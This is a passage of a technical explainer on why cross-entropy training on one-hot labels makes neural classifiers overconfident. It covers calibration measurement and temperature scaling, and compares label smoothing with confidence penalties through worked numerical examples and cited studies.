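# Label smoothing, confidence penalties and label correction: how changing the cross-entropy target changes a model's confidence

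## Why does training on one-hot labels make models overconfident?

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each of K possible answers. Similarly, a language model takes a text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Training data usually give one right answer per example, and the usual loss function, cross-entropy, is lowest when the model puts all of its probability on that answer. Models trained this way are often overconfident, meaning that they are right less often than their probabilities imply. Label smoothing, confidence penalties and label correction all modify this loss to change what a model learns from its labels.

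### Logits, predictions and cross-entropy

Take a model that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. For each photograph its last layer produces three unbounded scores, the *logits* z, and the softmax function turns them into a *prediction* p:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of (2, 1, 0) give p = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). The largest of these probabilities, 0.665, is the model's *confidence*. Adding a constant to all three logits leaves p unchanged, so p depends only on the differences between logits.

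*Entropy*, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, measures how spread out a prediction is. Here it is 0.832 nats (the unit for entropy computed with the natural logarithm). It can range from 0, when all the mass is on one class, to ln 3 ≈ 1.099, when the prediction is uniform.

Suppose the annotator wrote "cat". The *one-hot label* is then q = (1, 0, 0), and the cross-entropy between label and prediction is

H(q, p) = −Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ

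Only the cat term is nonzero, so the loss is −ln 0.665 = 0.408. Cross-entropy is always the sum of the target's entropy, H(q), and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ), which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. A one-hot label has zero entropy, so the whole 0.408 is divergence, which a model can in principle reduce to zero. A softer target has entropy that no model can remove. Against q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the same prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.808, of which 0.802 is the target's entropy and only 0.006 is divergence.

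### Where the gradient vanishes

Putting the softmax into the loss, and using the fact that the qₖ sum to 1, gives

L = −Σₖ qₖzₖ + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the first term with respect to zₖ is −qₖ. The derivative of the second is exp(zₖ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pₖ again. So

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − qₖ

For the cat photograph, the gradient is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). Gradient descent moves against it, raising the cat logit and lowering the other two. The gradient is zero only when p = q. With a one-hot label, this requires the correct class to have a probability of exactly 1, which the softmax cannot produce from finite logits. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which introduced label smoothing, gives the same gradient and notes that the model can approach the optimum only by making the correct logit much larger than all the others.

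Once a model classifies its training examples correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by scaling up its logits, without changing any of its answers. For example, multiplying the logits (4, 2, 0) by 2.5 gives (10, 5, 0). The model still answers "cat", but its confidence rises from 0.867 to 0.993 and the loss falls from 0.143 to 0.007.

If a linear classifier can classify every training example correctly, no finite set of weights minimises the loss. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that, under gradient descent, the weights then grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps t, while the training loss falls as 1/t. The direction of the weights, which alone determines the predicted class, settles towards the rule that separates the classes by the widest margin. If that rule gets even one held-out example wrong,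 the held-out loss must eventually rise, because the model gives the same wrong answer with increasing confidence.

Their proof covers deep networks only in restricted cases, but a convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, behaved in much the same way. Between epoch 50 and epoch 4000, the norm of the weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5, and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. Validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, so the network's probabilities got worse even though it classified more images correctly.

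### Unlimited data and memorised data

Overconfidence may seem surprising, because cross-entropy is a standard way to obtain good probabilities. It is a proper loss, meaning its expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true distribution of the label. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that minimizing such a loss guarantees calibrated predictions only with infinite data, and that predictions can be miscalibrated if the model overfits or cannot represent the true distribution.

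Suppose ten blurred photographs are labelled "cat" seven times, "dog" twice and "fox" once. If the photographs are identical, the model must predict the same probabilities p for all ten, and the gradients with respect to the logits add up to 10p − (7, 2, 1). That sum is zero at p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which finite logits can produce. The best prediction isn't one-hot, even though every label is, because the labels disagree. If the photographs instead differ in a few irrelevant pixels, and the model is large enough to tell them apart, each gradient is zero only when the prediction equals that photograph's own one-hot label. The model can then memorise all ten labels and push its confidence in each towards 1. Given an eleventh blurred photograph, it will probably be nearly certain of one class, though no guess could be right more than 70% of the time.

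A finite dataset of natural images is mostly of the second kind, since few images occur twice. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) trained a small vision transformer on 10,000 synthetic images of cars and trucks. During training, they measured its calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy, defined below) on training and test data. Before about batch 1000, the error was under 0.05 on both sets, although the model still misclassified over 20% of test images. The two errors then diverged. By batch 4032, the training calibration error was close to zero and the test calibration error was close to the test *error rate*, as one would expect of a model that is almost certain of everything. Models trained on fresh images throughout, and so with nothing to memorise, stayed well calibrated on test data.

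The network is calibrated on its training set, where it predicts every label correctly and with full confidence. Carrell and colleagues found across several architectures that calibration error increases from training to test data by no more than the error rate does. They observed this pattern empirically, with exceptions, and did not prove it. It explains why more data and stronger augmentation tend to improve calibration.

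Memorisation is probably not the only cause. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) analyses binary classifiers theoretically. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) summarises its result as showing that logistic regression is inherently overconfident, even with a large dataset and few parameters. Overfitting is still the standard explanation. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) describes overfitting under cross-entropy as the known cause of overconfidence, and its experiments train only a final linear layer, partly to limit that risk.

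### Measuring calibration

A model is *calibrated* if, among all the answers it gives with confidence c, a fraction c are right. Of a hundred answers at confidence 0.8, about eighty should be correct. Confidence varies continuously, so in practice researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

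where nₘ of the n predictions fall into bin m. Here is an invented example with 100 predictions:

| Confidence range | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| above 0.8 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.82 | +0.14 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.11.

The absolute value in the ECE formula discards the direction of the error. A model that is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.10 whether it gives every answer at confidence 0.9 or at 0.7, even though its confidence should be lowered in the first case and raised in the second. This is a serious limitation when evaluating methods meant to raise or lower confidence.

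Dropping the absolute value gives a *signed gap*, average confidence minus average accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model. In the example it is −0.01 + 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.09, slightly less than the ECE because the underconfident bin offsets part of the overconfidence in the others. (Some papers subtract confidence from accuracy instead, so the sign needs checking in each one.) Cancellation can in principle hide a badly calibrated model, so *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) recommends reporting the signed gap alongside ECE. The risk seems small in practice. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) found that the two figures were usually very close in size, since most models are either overconfident or underconfident on nearly all of their predictions.

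ECE also has two opposing statistical biases, identified by Minderer and colleagues. Averaging within bins hides some error, while small samples in each bin add spurious error. The second bias depends on the model's accuracy. Among the image models they compared, the more accurate ones looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. ECE values from papers with different binning are therefore only roughly comparable. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proposes an estimator that needs no bins and splits the calibration error exactly into overconfident and underconfident parts, but most published evidence uses binned ECE.

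The standard fix is *temperature scaling*, which divides all of a trained model's logits by a single number T before the softmax. T is chosen to minimize cross-entropy on held-out data. A T above 1 softens the predictions and a T below 1 sharpens them. Dividing the inflated logits (10, 5, 0) from above by T = 5 restores (2, 1, 0), and confidence drops from 0.993 to 0.665. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. The fitted T also indicates whether the model was overconfident (T > 1) or underconfident (T < 1), which ECE does not.

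### The 2017 measurements

The paper that made overconfidence a research topic in deep learning is by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Work from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on binary tasks. Guo and colleagues tested the networks of their own day on six image datasets and several text datasets, measured ECE with 15 bins, and compared ways to correct it after training. A selection of their results:

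| Dataset | Network | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-10 (images, 10 classes) | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet (images, 1000 classes) | DenseNet, 161 layers | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| 20 News (articles) | averaging network, 3 layers | 8.02% | 4.11% |
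| Reuters (articles) | averaging network, 3 layers | 0.85% | 0.91% |

On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of LeNet, a 1990s design, roughly matched its accuracy. The much deeper ResNet was more accurate and far more overconfident. To find out why, Guo and colleagues varied one design choice at a time. ECE rose with depth, width and the addition of batch normalisation, which stabilises training by rescaling a network's internal activations. It fell with more weight decay, which penalises large weights, and kept falling well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. They did not claim to have shown causes, but the pattern fits the account above, in which capacity makes memorisation possible and a penalty on weights limits the size of the logits.

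Their training curves agree with those of Soudry and colleagues. A 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 reached its lowest test cross-entropy soon after the learning rate was cut at epoch 250. Cross-entropy then rose while test error fell from 29% to 27%, so stopping at the lowest cross-entropy would have lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

The success of temperature scaling also suggests that the main fault in these networks was the overall size of their logits, since rescaling all the logits by a single number corrected most of the miscalibration. *Vector scaling* allows a separate factor for each class, but the fitted factors were nearly equal. *Matrix scaling*, which is far more flexible because it applies a full linear map to the logits, overfitted the held-out data and worsened the CIFAR-100 ResNet's calibration error to 25.49%.

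### Newer architectures

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that networks would become worse calibrated as they grew larger and more accurate. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and did not find this trend. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, neither of which uses convolutions, were among the most accurate models and also among the best calibrated, both before and after temperature scaling. Most models were still slightly overconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. Within most families the larger models were somewhat worse calibrated, as Guo and colleagues had found in 2017, but size did not explain the differences between families. The amount of pretraining data did not explain them either. One ResNet had an ECE of 0.0185 after temperature scaling, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues speculated that the architecture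 itself was responsible.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet and found the recent ones systematically underconfident rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while a vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively. The recent models' ECE appeared to improve on corrupted images, because corruption tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which offsets the initial underconfidence. For the same reason, a temperature fitted on clean images could make calibration worse on corrupted ones. It raised EVA's ECE by 0.034 on the most severe corruptions.

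Six models are not many, and Hekler and colleagues did not isolate a cause. They list architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularisation as candidates. When they fine-tuned some of the same architectures on images of skin lesions, calibration error again rose along with classification error under corruption, which led them to credit the training method for the robustness seen on ImageNet. Surveys like these are also confounded because they compare published models, which are not all trained on plain one-hot labels. The one strongly underconfident family that Minderer and colleagues examined, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was also the only one trained with label smoothing. The later findings therefore do not refute the argument from the gradient, but they do mean that nobody should assume a modern model is overconfident without measuring it.

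Models are still miscalibrated in one direction or the other. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 2,000 experiments on corrections applied after training and scored each method by the share of other methods it beat. On 20 multiclass vision experiments, which mix older and newer networks, leaving the model uncorrected beat fewer than 20% of the others. The best method, structured matrix scaling, beat close to 95%. It has as many parameters as the matrix scaling that failed in 2017 but adds penalties suited to the number of classes and samples, and it now outranks temperature scaling. But on classical models for tabular data with two classes, no method was consistently better than leaving the model uncorrected.

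### Three changes to the loss

Temperature scaling corrects confidence after training, while the methods in the table below change either the target or the loss during training. The numbers continue the cat example, with q = (1, 0, 0) and p = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). The uniform distribution is u, and ε and β set the strength of the change. Label correction usually raises confidence, even though its target looks softer than the label, because that target sharpens as the model's prediction does.

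| Method | What the model trains on | Cat example, ε = 0.1 | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | target (1−ε)q + εu | (0.933, 0.033, 0.033) | lowers it |
| Confidence penalty | target q, with βH(p) subtracted from the loss | (1, 0, 0), loss reduced by 0.832β | lowers it |
| Label correction | target (1−ε)q + εp | (0.967, 0.024, 0.009) | usually raises it |

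## How confident does label smoothing let a model become?

With one-hot labels, a model that already classifies its training examples correctly can keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident. Under label smoothing, the loss on a training example is lowest at a particular confidence and rises beyond it. For ten classes and the usual strength, ε = 0.1, that confidence is 0.91.

### The original proposal

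*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* gives two reasons to make models less confident. A model that learns to assign full probability to every training label may not generalise. It also becomes slow to adapt, because the gradient with respect to each logit lies between −1 and 1, while the gap between the correct logit and the others can grow very large.

The paper's remedy is to train on (1−ε)q + εu instead of q. It suggests using the overall frequency of each class as u, but its experiments use the uniform distribution, with ε = 0.1 and 1000 ImageNet classes. That value of ε is still in use, for example in the benchmark of *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty-aware machine learning.

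Smoothing improved accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, the network's best guess was wrong for 22.8% of images with smoothing and 23.1% without it, and all five of its best guesses were wrong for 6.1% with smoothing and 6.3% without it. The next change the paper tested, splitting a large convolution into smaller ones, cut the error rate for the best guess by another 1.2 points. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) later reported that adding smoothing to training raised the accuracy of three ImageNet networks by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

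### The loss and its gradient

Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so mixing two targets mixes two losses:

H((1−ε)q + εu, p) = (1−ε)H(q, p) + εH(u, p)

H(q, p) is the ordinary loss. H(u, p) is the average of −ln pₖ over all K classes, which is lowest when the prediction is uniform and grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero. It equals KL(u‖p) + ln K, so smoothing penalises the divergence of the prediction from uniform (a confidence penalty uses the same divergence with its arguments reversed). Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020) point out in *Generalized Entropy Regularization* that smoothing therefore prevents a model from giving any class a probability of exactly zero. They consider this a drawback for language generation, where some continuations are ungrammatical.

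Scaling the logits (4, 2, 0) up to (10, 5, 0) lowered the ordinary loss on the cat photograph. With ε = 0.1, the same change raises the loss:

| Logits | Confidence | 0.9 × H(q, p) | 0.1 × H(u, p) | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0) | 0.867 | 0.129 | 0.214 | 0.343 |
| (10, 5, 0) | 0.993 | 0.006 | 0.501 | 0.507 |

*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) rewrites the loss in a way that makes the reason clear. Let y be the labelled class and Mₖ = z_y − zₖ the margin by which its logit exceeds that of class k. Then

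L = (ε/K) Σₖ≠y Mₖ + ln(1 + Σₖ≠y exp(−Mₖ))

The logarithm is the ordinary loss, which shrinks exponentially as the margins grow, while the sum in front of it grows linearly. Beyond some point, widening the margins therefore increases the total loss.

The gradient has the same form as before, prediction minus target:

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − (1−ε)qₖ − ε/K

For the cat photograph with p = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), the smoothed gradient is (−0.268, 0.211, 0.057). The one-hot gradient was (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090), so training still raises the cat logit, but less strongly. At logits of (10, 5, 0), the smoothed gradient is (0.060, −0.027, −0.033), so gradient descent now lowers the cat logit and raises the other two.

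### Ten classes at ε = 0.1

The gradient is zero when the prediction equals the smoothed target. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, each class receives 0.1/10 = 0.01 from the uniform distribution, and the labelled class receives another 0.9. The target is therefore 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the other nine.

Under the softmax, the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits. The correct logit must then exceed each of the others by

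ln(0.91/0.01) = ln 91 ≈ 4.51

For any K and ε, the gap is ln(K/ε + 1 − K), which is infinite at ε = 0 and finite for any positive ε. *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification* (Yamasaki and Tanaka, 2023) also derives this formula.

The entropy of this prediction is 0.50 nats, out of a maximum of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The labelled class contributes −0.91 ln 0.91 ≈ 0.09 and the nine other classes together contribute 0.41, so most of the entropy comes from the 9% of probability that the model puts on wrong answers. The lowest achievable loss is also 0.50, the entropy of the target.

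Smoothing also changes the curvature of the loss near its minimum. The second derivative with respect to the correct logit is p(1−p), where p is the probability of the correct class. With one-hot labels, p tends to 1, so the curvature tends to 0. With smoothed labels, the minimum is at a p below 1, where the curvature is positive. At p = 0.91, it is 0.082. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) proves that the largest curvature with respect to a network's weights likewise tends to zero with one-hot labels and to a positive constant with smoothed ones.

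Training with label smoothing stops rewarding confidence above 0.91, but the softmax still allows the model to give a class 0.97 on a new photograph. A related method, *label relaxation*, doesn't push such high predictions back down. According to *probly*, its loss is zero whenever the classes other than the label together receive at most α of the probability. At α = 0.1, a prediction of 0.97 on the label has zero loss, whereas label smoothing would lower it.

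### Changing ε and the number of classes

The confidence at which the loss is lowest is 1 − ε(K−1)/K. The gap and entropy columns below are for ε = 0.1.

| Classes, K | Ceiling, ε = 0.05 | Ceiling, ε = 0.1 | Ceiling, ε = 0.2 | Logit gap | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.975 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 2.94 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.955 | 0.910 | 0.820 | 4.51 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.951 | 0.901 | 0.802 | 6.80 | 0.78 |
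| 1000 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 9.11 | 1.01 |
| 50,000 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 13.02 | 1.41 |

Beyond about ten classes, the ceiling hardly depends on K and is close to 1 − ε. The logit gap keeps growing with K because more classes share the same 10% of the probability. Entropy grows too, so two smoothed models with the same confidence can differ a lot in entropy if one has many more classes.

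Not all papers define ε the same way. He et al. put 1−ε on the label and divide ε among only the other K−1 classes. With 1000 classes this makes almost no difference, but with two classes and ε = 0.1 it lowers the confidence ceiling from 0.95 to 0.90.

He and colleagues also checked the predicted gap on real networks. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet with and without smoothing, then measured how far the largest logit stood above the average of the rest on validation images. With smoothing, the gaps centred on the theoretical value of about 9.1 and had fewer extremes, so the effect of smoothing carries over to images outside the training set. However, a gap of 9.1 does not guarantee a confidence of 0.90, because one of the other 999 logits can be close to the largest even when their average is far below it.

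Meister and colleagues found that label smoothing raised the entropy of translation models' predictions, as expected. On a large German–English dataset, the average normalised entropy was 0.11 without regularisation and 0.23 with label smoothing at ε = 0.1.

### When the label is truly uncertain

So far the label has been certain. Suppose instead that inputs of some kind have true class probabilities η = (η₁, …, η_K). Averaged over many such inputs, the one-hot labels equal η, so the smoothed labels average

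(1−ε)η + εu

This average is also the prediction that minimises the expected loss. With two classes and ε = 0.1, a true probability of 0.8 becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.77. For the ten identical blurred photographs, the prediction would be (0.663, 0.213, 0.123) instead of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

The shortfall in confidence is ε(η_max − 1/K), where η_max is the probability of the likeliest class. With two classes and ε = 0.1:

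| True probability of the likelier class | Best prediction under smoothing | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.030 |
| 0.99 | 0.941 | 0.049 |
| 1.00 | 0.950 | 0.050 |

Smoothing therefore distorts predictions most where the labels are most reliable. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (Li, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2020) derives this bias in terms of an ideal classifier's error rate, and proposes smoothing more where the classes overlap and less elsewhere. It also proves that the most likely class remains the most likely at any ε below 1, so smoothing does not reduce an ideal model's accuracy.

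Label smoothing guarantees underconfidence under the ideal conditions in which a model trained with ordinary cross-entropy would be calibrated. For example, on a ten-class task where the best possible accuracy is 90%, a perfect model trained with a smoothing weight of 0.1 would have an average confidence of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.82, a signed gap of −0.08. Since every prediction is underconfident, the ECE would also be 0.08. A real network trained on limited data starts out overconfident, and smoothing may cancel some of that error. Whether the two errors balance has to be measured.

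Temperature scaling cannot fully undo the bias, because the amount of correction varies with the true probability. In the two-class case, restoring 0.77 to 0.8 takes a temperature of 0.87, while restoring 0.941 to 0.99 takes 0.60. The exact correction is to reverse the mixing:

ηₖ = (pₖ − ε/K)/(1−ε)

Yamasaki and Tanaka point out that this formula can return invalid probabilities. If a two-class model trained at ε = 0.1 gives 0.97 to one class, the formula returns 1.02 for that class and −0.02 for the other.

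Yamasaki and Tanaka propose smoothing the prediction inside the loss as well as the label. The optimum is then η itself, and there is no upper limit on the logits. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer ResNet trained this way had a test error of 7.0% at ε = 0.2, against 7.8% with ordinary smoothing, and 7.4% against 9.5% at ε = 0.8. They conclude that keeping the logits small is harmful, and that any benefit of smoothing comes from making the loss less sensitive to outlying examples. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because they trained without weight decay, tested no strength below 0.2 and used the test set to choose when to stop training. The usual recipe at ε = 0.1 might behave differently.

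### Smoothing as random label flipping

The smoothed target can also be read as the average label when errors are introduced at a fixed rate. If a training example keeps its label with probability 1−ε each time it comes up, and otherwise gets a class drawn at random from all K, its average label is (1−ε)q + εu. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* introduces label smoothing as this averaged effect of dropping labels during training.

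With ten classes and ε = 0.1, random flipping would on average label a cat photograph "cat" 91 times out of 100 and give it each of the other nine labels once. The gradients over those 100 visits add up to 100p − (91, 1, …, 1), which is zero when p equals the smoothed target. Flipping gives a photograph that everyone would call a cat a finite optimum, just as disagreement between annotators did for the blurred photographs. The flips must be drawn afresh on every visit, because a large network could memorise a permanent wrong label.

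Xie, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *DisturbLabel*, trained networks with actual flips. They used LeNet, the small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Flipping at a rate of 10% or 20% lowered the test error on both datasets. It helped most when data were scarce:

| MNIST training digits | Test error, normal labels | Test error, random flipping |
|---|---|---|
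| 600 | 10.92% | 6.38% |
| 6,000 | 2.83% | 1.89% |
| 60,000 | 0.86% | 0.66% |

Xie and colleagues also trained on the averaged soft labels, which give the same expected gradient as flipping but less noisy updates. Accuracy was nearly the same as with one-hot labels. This suggests that the benefit of flipping comes at least partly from the randomness and not from the lower ceiling on confidence. Xie and colleagues interpret the noise as an implicit average over many networks, each trained on a different set of corrupted labels. However, their finding that soft labels do not help comes from one small network, and the ImageNet results above contradict it as a general rule.

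### Effects on the course of training

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Label Smoothing*, propose that smoothing helps by making updates less noisy. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, and they call the variance of this estimate σ². They then replace each label with a substitute, such as the uniform distribution, and write the resulting mean squared error about the true gradient as δσ². With a smoothing strength of 1/(1+δ), they prove a bound on the average squared size of the true gradient after T steps:

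2F₀/(ηT) + 2δσ²

Here F₀ is the initial loss and η, in this formula only, is the learning rate. The left-hand term shrinks toward zero with more training, but 2δσ² remains. If δ is small enough for the required tolerance τ, the number of steps needed to reduce the gradient's size to τ grows as 1/τ² instead of the usual 1/τ⁴. If δ is larger, the formula doesn't guarantee that the gradient's size will reach τ, however long training continues.

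The theorem fits ordinary practice poorly because its speed-up needs δ to be far below 1, and hence a smoothing strength close to 1, whereas a typical strength of 0.1 corresponds to δ = 9. A substitute label accurate enough to give such a small δ would have to contain information about the right answer, which a uniform distribution does not. Xu and colleagues suggest taking the substitute from a trained model.

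Their analysis led them to a practical proposal, to smooth labels early in training and return to one-hot labels later. They tested it with an 18-layer ResNet, averaging over five runs:

| Dataset | One-hot | Smoothing throughout | Smoothing, then one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) | 82.31% | 82.80% | 83.93% |
| CUB-2011 (200 bird species) | 75.31% | 76.97% | 77.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.87% | 77.77% | 78.04% |

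The last column gives the best result from several switching times, judged on test accuracy, so it probably makes the switch look somewhat better than it is. Smoothing throughout training also slightly lowered the share of dog and bird images with the right answer among the top five. Switching back to one-hot labels restores the incentive to push confidence towards 1, and only the limited number of remaining epochs keeps confidence from rising further.

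Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, study what smoothing does to the rule that a linear classifier learns. They treat it as one of many penalties on the logits. The smoothed loss is (1−ε) times the ordinary loss plus ε times

f(z) = ln Σₖ exp(zₖ) − (1/K) Σₖ zₖ

This is H(u, p) written in terms of logits, and it is convex. Adding such a penalty gives every training example a finite best set of logits, with a high value for the labelled class and the same lower value for every other class. A linear classifier trained with the penalty gathers the logits of each class as tightly as possible around their target, rather than settling towards the widest margin as in Soudry and colleagues' proof.

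A linear model usually cannot place every example exactly on the target. The direction of its weights determines how tight the cluster is, and their length determines where the cluster lies. For two classes with Gaussian data, Beck and colleagues prove that the best direction is that of Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method from 1936 that separates the class means as far as possible relative to the spread within each class. The form and strength of the penalty change the best length but not the best direction. As long as ε is not zero, it therefore controls how confident the classifier becomes but has almost no influence on which answers it gives.

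If the logits are loosely clustered, their average also falls short of the target. Beck and colleagues calculate that, for a loss that is quadratic around a target logit a, the average logit is a/(1+r²), where r is the ratio of the logits' standard deviation to their mean. At r = 0.5, the average is 80% of the target.

The change of direction can improve accuracy considerably, at least in an idealised case where one direction in the data separates the classes without noise and all the others contain only noise. In the limit of many features, a classifier with a logit penalty then generalises perfectly if it has more than one training example per feature, whereas without the penalty it needs more than two. With a very weak penalty, the classifier first overfits and finds the right rule only much later. When the informative direction is also noisy, the penalty helps at some noise levels and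 hurts at others.

Beck and colleagues tested the theory on photographs of planes and cats by training a linear classifier on features from a frozen ResNet. As predicted, accuracy jumped when they introduced a penalty, then stayed roughly level as they strengthened it. However, they penalized the square of the logits instead of using label smoothing, and the theory does not yet cover networks that learn their own features.

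## How does a confidence penalty differ from label smoothing?

Label smoothing lowers a model's confidence by changing the label, while a confidence penalty keeps the one-hot label and adds a loss term that grows as the prediction's entropy falls. When the label is certain, the same prediction can minimize both losses, but the two methods treat extreme predictions and conflicting labels differently.

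### Subtracting entropy from the loss

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, proposed the loss

L = H(q, p) − βH(p)

The confidence penalty reduces the loss by β ln K for a uniform prediction over K classes, but not at all for a prediction with all its mass on one class, which has zero entropy. The argument for penalizing confident outputs is that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers are part of what it has learned. Those probabilities also have a natural scale, which individual weights lack.

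The derivative of the entropy with respect to a logit is

∂H/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(−ln pᵢ − H)

Here −ln pᵢ measures how surprising class i would be, and H is the average surprise. Raising a logit therefore raises the entropy if its class is more surprising than average, and lowers it otherwise. For the cat photograph, with p = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and H = 0.832, the entropy gradient is (−0.283, 0.141, 0.142). The gradient of the whole loss is

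∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ + βpᵢ(ln pᵢ + H)

At β = 0.1 this gives (−0.307, 0.231, 0.076), which lies between the one-hot gradient and the gradient for smoothing at ε = 0.1. At logits of (10, 5, 0), smoothing lowers the cat logit, but it still rises under the penalty, at half the speed of plain cross-entropy. Because the correction depends on p, no fixed soft label reproduces it, and the equivalent target can have negative entries.

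The idea is older than deep learning. The maximum-entropy principle, which Edwin Jaynes set out in 1957, recommends the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts. Pereyra and colleagues also cite work from 1996 that added a slowly changing entropy term when training small networks, although the benefit faded quickly beyond eight hidden units. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, researchers have rewarded entropy since at least 1991 to stop the program from settling on one action too early. (Some work on fine-tuning language models reverses the sign and penalises high entropy, as *Entropy Regularization* (2026) does.)

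Exploration matters most early in reinforcement learning, whereas supervised models tend to overfit late. Pereyra and colleagues therefore suggest increasing β during training, or charging only for predictions whose entropy is below a threshold Γ:

L = H(q, p) + β max(0, Γ − H(p))

(The paper has a minus sign before β here, which would reward low entropy.) The threshold sped up convergence in the paper's early tests, but most of its experiments use the plain penalty, which has one fewer setting to tune.

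### Reversing the divergence

Up to constants and an overall scale, smoothing and the penalty each add a divergence to the ordinary loss:

- Smoothing adds KL(u‖p) = −ln K − (1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ
- The penalty adds KL(p‖u) = ln K − H(p)

Pereyra and colleagues point out this relationship, but their printed formula for smoothing subtracts KL(u‖p) instead of adding it. Minimising that loss would drive confidence up without limit.

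As Adaimi, Kreiss and Alahi (2019), in *Deep Visual Re-Identification with Confidence*, explain, the reversal changes how much each class counts. KL(u‖p) weights all classes equally, while KL(p‖u) weights them by the model's own prediction. With ten classes, a class at probability 0.000001 adds 1.15 to KL(u‖p) but changes KL(p‖u) by only about 0.00001. KL(u‖p) therefore has no upper limit, whereas KL(p‖u) can never exceed ln K. With three classes, that limit is 1.099:

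| Logits | Confidence | KL(u‖p) | KL(p‖u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 0.867 | 1.04 | 0.66 |
| (10, 5, 0) | 0.993 | 3.91 | 1.06 |
| (100, 50, 0) | 1.000 | 48.90 | 1.10 |

*The Devil is in the Margin* (Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2021) describes both methods as soft versions of the same constraint, that all logits be equal, but proves this only for smoothing. When the gap between logits is wide, smoothing pulls them together with nearly constant strength, while the penalty's pull approaches zero as the gap widens.

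The penalty still has a finite optimum, because the ordinary loss fades even faster than the entropy. When the correct logit exceeds all the others by a large margin M, the ordinary loss is about (K−1)e^(−M), while the entropy is about (K−1)(M+1)e^(−M), larger by a factor of M+1. With the entropy weighted by β, the two gradients balance when M is close to 1/β.

### The best prediction for a certain label

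For the exact optimum, set the gradient to zero. For a wrong class, qᵢ = 0, so

ln pᵢ = −H − 1/β

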